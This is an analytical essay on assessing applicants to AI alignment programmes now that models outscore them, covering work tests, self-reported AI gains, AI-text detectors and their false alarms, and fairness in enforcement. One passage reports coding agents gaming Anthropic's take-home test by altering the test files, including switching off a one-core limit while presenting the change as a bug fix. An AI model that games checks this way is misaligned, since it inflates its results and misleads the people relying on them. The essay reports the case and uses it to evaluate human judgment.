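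Suppose a realistic test measures a skill that correlates 0.6 with job performance, but scores are so bunched that they correlate only 0.3 with that skill. The test's correlation with performance is then 0.18. A set of strange puzzles might measure a less relevant skill, which correlates 0.4 with performance, but measure it well, with scores that correlate 0.8 with the skill. The puzzles' correlation with performance is then 0.32, so they predict performance better than the realistic test even though they look nothing like the job. They lose this advantage if the correlation between puzzle skill and performance is below about 0.23, and Hume has published nothing that rules this out.

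Even the realistic version of the test left out much of the job. When Anthropic announced Opus 4.5, it noted that the test doesn't cover collaboration, communication or the instincts people develop over years, which is a good reason not to conclude that the model could replace the engineers it outscored.

Alignment programmes may have an easier choice than Hume had, because alignment researchers often work on questions that nobody has written up, so a task can be unfamiliar and still resemble the job. For example, a programme could ask applicants to design a new AI evaluation. Many alignment researchers do this as part of their ordinary work, and models still did badly at it in METR's November tests. However, an expert would have to judge the designs, whereas a computer can score Hume's test by counting instructions.

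### Whether the puzzles survived

It isn't publicly known whether the puzzle version still works. The most recent report on it, TechSpot's *Anthropic manager drops coding interviews after realizing Claude is better at them* (30 October 2026), describes the puzzles as Hume's current test, but it relies on his January account, which covers no model later than Opus 4.5. Nobody seems to have published a later model's score on the puzzles.

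The puzzles in the third version of Anthropic's test have probably lost much of their value, at least when candidates can use any model. The first version lasted a little over a year and the second about six months. The third has been in use for about a year, if Anthropic hasn't replaced it, and models have improved a lot since it was introduced. Fable 5 reached 999 cycles on the old test, which doesn't prove that it can solve unfamiliar puzzles. But Hume needed colleagues to confirm that people could beat Opus 4.5 on the new puzzles, so their lead may never have been large.

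Elsewhere at Anthropic, one manager stopped giving candidates small coding challenges in October. In *Hunger beats tenure*, Rieseberg (2026) writes that these challenges used to be a "weak but useful predictor" of success on his teams. He dropped them because Claude is now better at them than candidates are, and because his most effective engineers succeed regardless of how well they do on such tests.

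An unaided interview can still be useful even if Claude codes better than every applicant, just as an arithmetic test can still show which applicants are better at arithmetic even though a calculator would beat them all. His observation about effective engineers is more relevant, but he compares only people Anthropic had already hired, and selection can hide the value of coding skill, as it may have done at MATS. He also argues that knowing frameworks and libraries matters less when an agent can supply that knowledge, and this argument doesn't depend on the comparison.

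Rieseberg hasn't settled on a replacement. According to TechSpot, he currently looks through résumés and portfolios for small prototypes that show taste, empathy and principled thinking. An agent can build a prototype over a weekend, so applicants' code will be similar in quality, just as their other scores will be. What they choose to build may still differ, provided they didn't ask a model for the idea.

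### Longer tasks, oral defences and graded judgment

Tests could use longer tasks instead of stranger ones. In January 2026, people could still beat Claude on the old take-home if they had unlimited time. But the task length at which people start to outperform AI keeps growing, and applicants have limited free time. Hume had to shorten his test because four hours was already too much. A task too long for today's agents would need to last many days, and it would be unfair to ask for that without pay. For a programme that can pay, Neel Nanda's five-week exploration phase is a better example to follow than a longer take-home.

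A programme can also get long pieces of work by running an open contest, which people enter by choice. OpenAI ran one in machine learning, partly to find talent. OpenAI's *What Parameter Golf taught us* reports that open-ended challenges can reveal exceptional taste and persistence. It also reports that entrants used coding agents widely, which let more people take part but made entries harder to review, score and credit to the right person. OpenAI reproduced every record-breaking entry itself, which an alignment programme with three staff would struggle to do.

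A programme can also keep its existing take-home and question applicants about their submissions. On Hume's old test, an interviewer might ask why the program no longer has to wait for data, or how the cycle count would change if the chip could fetch twice as much per cycle. Lena and Omar will probably give very different answers, even if both have submitted the model's solution.

An interviewer's questions about a submitted solution can be ones a model could answer, as long as applicants answer without one. Applicants can prepare by having a model explain the solution, but somebody who learns enough that way to answer new questions does understand it. The interview can't show whether they could have found the solution themselves.

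Questioning 1,000 people for 20 minutes each would take 333 hours of staff time, so most programmes would want to question only the best applicants. The take-home can't identify them if everyone has the model's score. The programme then needs another way to choose, such as a written answer about the applicant's own research ideas, or a lottery among those who passed.

Assessors can also grade applicants' judgment instead of their output. The old take-home is a good example because agents cheated on it. Anthropic reports that every solution below 1,300 cycles it received on the first day was invalid because a language model had changed the tests to make the problem easier. In the example Anthropic describes, a model finds that the simulator can support several cores, writes a program for them and gets no improvement. It then finds a setting that limits the chip to one core and changes it as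 if fixing a bug.

The people who submitted these solutions had presumably checked the cycle count but not how the agent achieved it. If nobody else checked, scoring by output would rank them first. An assessor who cares about judgment could give every applicant such a solution and ask whether to accept it. For example, the agent might have cut the count from 2,400 to 1,200 by doubling the number of cores, which is no real improvement. An applicant who thinks to compare the test files with the originals could discover this in seconds.

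This exercise is as realistic for alignment work as asking applicants to find the leak in the lie-detection script. But once the exercise is well known, applicants will tell their agents to look for altered tests, and the assessor will need a new example. Judgment is also harder to score consistently than a cycle count, and employers' scoring sheets for assisted work have the same problem.

Of these remedies, questioning applicants about their own work seems the best default for an alignment programme, because it is the least likely to need redesigning after each new model and it works with realistic tasks. A programme that tries out its task on an agent beforehand should allow the agent as large a thinking budget as applicants could afford. Hume almost adopted the transposition problem because he had tested it with too small a budget.

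### Why applicants' own estimates can't replace a test

METR's trials of developer productivity suggest that applicants wouldn't know how much they get done with AI, so asking them is probably not a good substitute for a test, though it would be much easier.

In early 2025, METR studied 16 experienced open-source developers on 246 tasks from their own projects, deciding at random whether they could use AI for each task. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, but, as Dubach points out, the developers thought it had made them 20% faster.

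Those tools are now long out of date. METR's follow-up (2026), which began in August 2025, covered 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. With AI, tasks took 18% less time for the ten developers from the first trial (range: 38% less to 9% more) and 4% less for the 47 new ones (range: 15% less to 9% more). METR thinks the true benefit was probably larger, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, though METR's cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour may also have been a reason. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI.

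Holding back a few tasks from a trial can hide most of the benefit of AI. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours without AI. AI saves 5% of the time on eight of them and 80% on the other two. If the developer submits only the eight, the measured saving is 5%, but the saving across all ten tasks is 20%.

So the follow-up doesn't show how far off developers' estimates are now. Some developers report very large gains, and METR still regards such reports as potentially quite unreliable. But developers evidently had some idea which tasks suited AI, so their estimates have some value. TFD (2026), in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, found that AI shortened tasks by about 12% where developers had expected substantial savings, compared with 6% overall.

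A programme needs to know which applicants work well with AI. If everyone overestimated their gain from AI by the same amount, their reports would still rank them correctly. We can't tell from METR's first trial whether the developers' errors were that uniform, because each developer completed only about 15 tasks, far too few for a good estimate of one person's gain. But it would be rash to rely on applicants' own reports when the developers' reports got the direction of the average effect wrong, and applicants have a reason to exaggerate that the developers didn't have.

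A work test avoids the problem that spoiled the follow-up, because the assessor chooses the task and applicants can't hold back tasks they dislike. METR is also considering trials with fixed tasks. But some of METR's developers found it hard to say how long a task had taken, because they worked on something else while an agent ran. Applicants will have the same trouble with any take-home test where they report their own hours, and two honest people could report quite different hours for the same work.

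## Whether a ban can be enforced fairly

A signed promise does little to stop applicants from using AI. Since 2023, an American master's programme in public policy has made applicants attest that they wrote their essays without generative AI, but it never ran the essays through a detector. Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, ran the essays from 7,462 applications through one and found that, despite this attestation, 56% of the 2025 applicants had submitted at least one essay written mainly by AI.

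MATS does check applications for AI-written text, and data from its summer 2026 round give some idea of what such checks can achieve.

### AI-written answers at MATS

MATS ran applicants' answers through Pangram, a commercial AI-text detector that scores each text from 0 to 1. According to the unsigned analysis of MATS data, 772 of the 2,104 applicants whose text Pangram could check (37%) had at least one answer that scored 0.9 or more. The share of flagged answers ranged from 7% for one writing sample to about half for the questions on technical governance.

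Most applicants answered a question about their theory of change, meaning how they expect their work to make AI safer. Pangram flagged 430 of these answers and rated 1,546 as human-written. Streams later ranked 5.1% of the flagged applicants and 9.7% of the others.

The analysis can't show whether using AI hurt these applicants' chances. People who let a model write their answers may have been weaker applicants anyway, or the model may have given worse answers than they would have. Differences between tracks could also produce a gap between AI users and other applicants. Suppose two tracks have 1,000 applicants each, and streams in each track rank AI users and non-users at the same rate. In one track, 20% of applicants use AI and streams rank 12% of applicants. In the other, 50% use AI and streams rank 4%. Across both tracks, streams rank 6.3% of the AI users and 8.9% of the rest, even though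 no stream penalises anyone for using AI.

Isley and colleagues had applicants' complete files, so they could adjust for many such differences. Before adjustment, each AI-written essay was associated with a 7.7-point lower chance of admission. Adjusting for grades, test scores, references and several hundred other details reduced the gap to 1.5 points. If MATS's 4.6-point gap shrank by the same proportion, about one point would remain.

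Mentors don't seem to have penalised AI-written answers much. Language models graded the second stage, and flagged applicants already had lower composite scores there. Streams reviewed applicants at the third stage, and among the 765 empirical applicants with checked text who reached it, Pangram's scores barely predicted who got ranked (AUC 0.55).

Some of the 772 may also have thought they were following the rules, which the analysis wanted MATS to make more explicit.

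### Cheating on the research-taste test

The results of MATS's research-taste test are easier to interpret, because the 24 people (out of 393) labelled as having cheated with AI can be compared with others who had similar scores.

| Grade | Applicants | Average score | Ranked by a stream |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exceeds expectations | 55 | 64.4 | 26 (47%) |
| Meets expectations | 173 | 53.2 | 49 (28%) |
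| Near expectations | 91 | 45.9 | 19 (21%) |
| Below expectations | 50 | 34.6 | 6 (12%) |
| Cheated | 24 | 64.2 | 3 (12.5%) |

The people labelled as cheats scored as well as the top group, but streams ranked them about as rarely as they ranked the bottom group. If streams had ranked them as often as the top group, about 11 of the 24 would have been ranked instead of three. The label, or whatever led to it, probably kept them from being ranked. Streams still invited ten of them to a further step, so some mentors may not have seen the label or may have thought the offence minor.

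Anyone who used AI in the same way without MATS noticing presumably got a similar score. The analysis doesn't say how MATS identified the 24, so outsiders can't estimate how many it missed. If it caught half, it missed another 24, who could make up a large part of the top group of only 55 people. But MATS may have looked hardest at surprisingly high scores, in which case the people it missed probably did less well.

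### How many flags are correct

A detector can flag honest applicants and miss dishonest ones. Suppose 100 of 1,000 applicants break the rule and the detector catches 90 of them. If it also flags 1% of the 900 honest applicants, that adds nine people, and 90 of the 99 flags (91%) are correct. If it flags 5% of them, that adds 45, and only 90 of the 135 flags (67%) are correct. If a programme then rejected everyone flagged, a third of the people it rejected would be honest.

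Flags become less reliable when fewer people cheat. If only 20 of the 1,000 applicants cheat, the same detector, which catches 90% of cheaters and wrongly flags 5% of honest applicants, flags 18 cheaters and 49 honest applicants, so 27% of its flags are correct.

Programmes usually check several answers from each person, which makes a false flag more likely for honest applicants. With four answers each, a 1% false-alarm rate per answer and independent errors, an honest applicant has a 3.9% chance of at least one flag. The number of honest applicants flagged then rises from nine to about 35. Even at that rate, only about 80 of MATS's 2,104 applicants would have been falsely flagged, far fewer than the 772 who were flagged. Most of the flagged answers must therefore have come from a model, although the model may only have reworded an applicant's own draft.

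The best detectors now seem to wrongly flag far less than 1% of human-written text. In *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, Nakajima and Mizuno (2026) found that Pangram wrongly flagged one of 5,000 scientific abstracts published before ChatGPT existed. A newer version flagged two of the 20,100 web pages that *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) used as a control group. However, application essays may be harder to judge than published abstracts.

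Missed cases are now the bigger problem. When Nakajima and Mizuno had 23 models rewrite abstracts, Pangram missed between 6.5% and 79.8% of the results, depending on which model did the rewriting. At the highest miss rate, Pangram would catch about 20 of the 100 rule-breakers and probably flag no honest applicants. A programme might disqualify only one of two applicants who cheated in the same way, because they used different models.

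Even a tiny false-alarm rate can lead to a false accusation if enough people apply. A detector that wrongly flags one in 5,000 honest applicants has about a 16% chance of flagging at least one in a pool of 900. The machine-learning conference ICML used a method with a much lower risk to enforce a ban on AI use by some of its reviewers. ICML's *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (2026) puts the chance of wrongly flagging even one review at 0.01%.

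An organisation could decide how many false alarms it will accept before it chooses a detector. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) proposes such a method, which Chicago Booth's *Digital inkpot* also describes. The organisation sets a limit, such as wrongly flagging 0.5% of human-written texts, and compares detectors at that limit. Among 900 honest applicants, 0.5% is still four or five people. Jabarian and Imas also recommend regular audits, and Nakajima and Mizuno would recheck a detector after every new model release.

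### Other means of enforcement

Monitored tests and live interviews can prevent applicants from using AI, while other methods check for signs of AI use afterwards. Each method can be unfair to honest applicants.

| Method | What it can establish | How an honest applicant can lose out | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text detector | That a model probably wrote a passage | The detector is wrong, or a model only corrected the grammar | Very little, until people appeal |
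| Monitored test | That the applicant worked without an assistant | The software reports an innocent movement or another person in the room | Applicants' privacy |
| In-person interview | That the applicant can solve or explain something alone | Nerves, or slow spoken English | Staff time, travel and visas |
| Questions about submitted work | That the applicant understands the work | They misread a question or have forgotten a detail | Staff time |
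| Records of how the work developed | That the applicant's own draft came first | They kept no records because nobody had asked for them | Time to keep and read the records |

In-person interviews are the hardest of these checks to cheat in, but questions about submitted work are cheaper. Researchers have recently tested how well such questions distinguish people who wrote the work from people who didn't.

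In *greCAPTCHA* (Payan, Gyevnár and colleagues, 2026), 31 researchers each answered eight questions about one of their own papers and eight about a paper they didn't know. A language model wrote the questions and scored the answers. The scores separated the two kinds of paper with an AUC of 0.90, which is good but not accurate enough to disqualify anybody. If both sets of scores are normally distributed with the same spread, a pass mark that 95% of authors reach would also let through about 43% of people who didn't write the paper. Somebody who had spent an evening studying a model's work would presumably do better than the researchers did on an unfamiliar paper.

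Participants thought detailed questions about minor points gave better evidence than questions about a paper's motivation. An assessor could therefore ask why an applicant chose a particular test set, not just why the project matters. Payan and colleagues suggest using their method to screen applicants too, but they warn that a failed answer doesn't by itself show that somebody lacks understanding.

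In August 2026, Nihar Shah, a co-author of that paper and an editor-in-chief of the journal TMLR, invited authors from ten submissions he was about to reject to discuss their work. He met authors from seven of them, according to 机器之心's news report *AI代写论文露馅？* (2026). For one paper, they answered everything. For three, they could explain the general idea but not the technical details, and for the other three they couldn't answer basic questions. Since Shah chose only papers he was rejecting, a typical group of authors would surely do better.

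Two of the authors who had failed basic questions later emailed him answers, which Pangram scored as entirely AI-written. This is a good reason to ask such questions live. The author who answered everything had made a major error in one of the paper's main results, so an assessor still has to check the work itself.

From January 2027, TMLR will require interviews with some submitting authors before full review. It will use an automated system to handle the number of interviews, as TMLR's *Towards More Ambitious and Responsible Research* (2026) explains.

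A fellowship can question fewer people about their take-homes by waiting until it is about to make offers. MATS made about 120 offers in summer 2026, so 15 minutes with each person would have taken 30 hours. If somebody clearly didn't understand their own take-home, MATS could have given the place to somebody on its waiting list, which would at least have helped some of the honest applicants who only just missed out.

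### Records and appeals at NeurIPS

An honest person flagged by a detector may be able to clear themselves with a record such as a document's version history. NeurIPS, a large AI conference, relied on such records in June 2026 for some of its position papers, in which researchers argue for a view. Authors could use AI for small changes such as copy-editing, but had to write the paper themselves and declare how they had used AI.

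The AI detector Pangram gave 273 of the 969 submissions its maximum score, according to NeurIPS (2026). A maximum score meant that Pangram had flagged every passage, not that a model had written every word. As a check, the organisers ran Pangram on 159 pre-ChatGPT papers from a 2022 conference, and none reached half the maximum. When they had it score shorter passages, the share of submissions that scored at least 90% fell from 42.7% to 12.7%, so a detector's settings can matter as much as its accuracy.

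The organisers rejected 178 submissions without an ordinary appeal:

- For 77 of them, a score of at least 90% was enough.
- Another 79 scored at least 80%, and the organisers also considered the authors' other submissions, such as a second rejected paper.
- The other 22 scored at least 50%, but their authors had said they used no AI or had declared nothing.

The lower threshold for the last group gives authors a reason to be honest about using AI.

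Another 123 submissions scored between 80% and 90%, and their authors had until 15 June to defend them. They had to provide a version history that included a draft from before they used AI, the version just after the main AI edits, and the final paper. They also had to show that the AI had added no new substance and that people had checked its changes.

NeurIPS put the burden of proof on authors, and argues that reviewers shouldn't have to sort responsible from irresponsible use. That is reasonable if authors know beforehand what they will have to prove, but the policy had asked them only for a declaration and a promise. An honest author who hadn't kept old drafts therefore had about two weeks to find other evidence. Authors with the highest scores normally couldn't present records, although a false flag would have hurt them most. NeurIPS doesn't appear to have published how many appeals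 succeeded.

ICLR, another AI conference, was more cautious. It used detectors only to choose papers for closer inspection and acted only if a senior reviewer found concrete evidence of a problem.

An alignment programme could tell applicants at the start to write in an editor that saves earlier versions, and ask for the history only if a detector flagged their answer and they were otherwise likely to get a place. It would give every applicant the right to reply before rejecting them. A version history covers only the document, so it can support an applicant's account but not prove it. An interviewer could ask about anything that remained unclear.

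### Applicants who write in a second language

Some AI detectors are useless for judging people who write in a second language. In *Style as a Confound*, Park, Jeong and Kim (2026) ran 13 publicly available detectors on manuscripts that non-native English speakers had written before ChatGPT. The false-alarm rates ranged from 0% to 100%. After a human editor corrected the English, some detectors flagged more of the manuscripts and others flagged fewer.

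They didn't test Pangram or include native speakers for comparison. Isley and colleagues, who used the commercial detector GPTZero, found no sign that it gave more false alarms for international applicants. Turnitin, which sells a detector, reported a difference only for texts shorter than 300 words. MATS asked Winter 2027 applicants for answers as short as about 200 words, so a programme should test its detector on texts of that length by second-language writers.

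Even a perfect detector would affect international applicants more, because more of them use AI. In the 2025 public policy applications, GPTZero flagged at least one essay from 69% of international applicants and 39% of domestic ones. If a programme had equal numbers of each and rejected everyone flagged, international applicants would fall from half of the pool to a third.

Whether that is unfair depends on what people used AI for. An applicant who let a model supply the ideas has no good grounds for complaint. But someone who wrote a thoughtful answer in Portuguese and had a model translate it would lose a place because of their English, which matters much less to their research than their ideas do. A detector is poorly suited to this case. *Claiming to Detect AI-Written Texts* (2026) notes that the documentation for Pangram 4.1 lists AI translations as outside the detector's scope.

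A programme should say whether applicants may use AI to translate or correct their own drafts. Allowing both seems fairer, but it makes an AI detector's flags harder to interpret. In a NeurIPS test of only ten text samples, the detector Pangram didn't flag proofreading or light copy-editing, so a programme could probably permit those and still use a detector. If it permits translation, it would need a record of the original draft or a conversation with the applicant about it.

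### Disabled applicants

Weak evidence suggests that AI detectors flag autistic writers more often than others. Chambers and Kelley (2026), in *The misclassification of autistic writing as AI-generated*, ran about 60,000 Reddit posts through a detector that OpenAI released in 2019. It flagged 1.9% of posts from forums for autistic people and 1.5% from general forums. They couldn't confirm who was autistic, and modern detectors may behave differently. Still, a programme can't assume that a detector with a low overall error rate is equally accurate for everyone.

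A ban can also cover tools that disabled people need. An applicant with dyslexia might use a language model to check spelling, and one with injured hands might dictate to software that tidies up the sentences. MATS's general rule doesn't mention such tools, so these applicants have to ask MATS or risk disqualification.

Enforcement methods need exceptions too. Monitoring software may flag somebody as suspicious for reading aloud or often looking away from the screen. Live questions are hard for an applicant with a stammer, but a programme can let them type their answers under supervision, as all participants in the greCAPTCHA study did.

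Programmes could invite requests for adjustments well before each test and have someone who doesn't grade applicants decide on them. Mentors don't need to know which applicants received one. An adjustment should also preserve the test's purpose. A spelling checker changes nothing important in an essay about research ideas, but a coding agent would make a test of unaided programming pointless.

### When a language model grades the applications

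In summer 2026, MATS used language models to screen applicants and grade their materials, though its general rule bars applicants from using them to write. The two policies are compatible because MATS wants to learn how applicants think, but only needs the grader to be accurate.

The more serious worry is that a model may give higher marks to AI-written text, which would reward people for breaking the rule. Isley and colleagues had a language model grade the public policy essays, and average marks rose sharply after the release of ChatGPT, mostly because of better grammar, style and clarity. At MATS, applicants with flagged answers had slightly lower composite scores, so the graders evidently didn't favour AI-written text enough to put those applicants ahead. But they might have scored even lower if they had written their own answers.

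MATS could test in an afternoon whether its automated grader rewards wording. It would take 100 answers that people had written themselves, have a model reword them without changing the content, and have the grader mark both versions. If the reworded answers got higher marks, MATS would need to fix the grader's instructions or have people do the grading.

Human graders have their own bias. Admissions staff in Isley and colleagues' experiment gave lower marks to essays they suspected of being AI-written, even after the researchers adjusted for essay quality and GPTZero's classification. The staff were often wrong, since GPTZero classified about a third of the suspected essays as human-written or only partly AI-written. An honest applicant with a stiff style could lose marks and never learn that anyone had suspected them. Graders should mark the answer as if it were the applicant's own and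 report any suspicion separately, so that somebody can ask the applicant about it.
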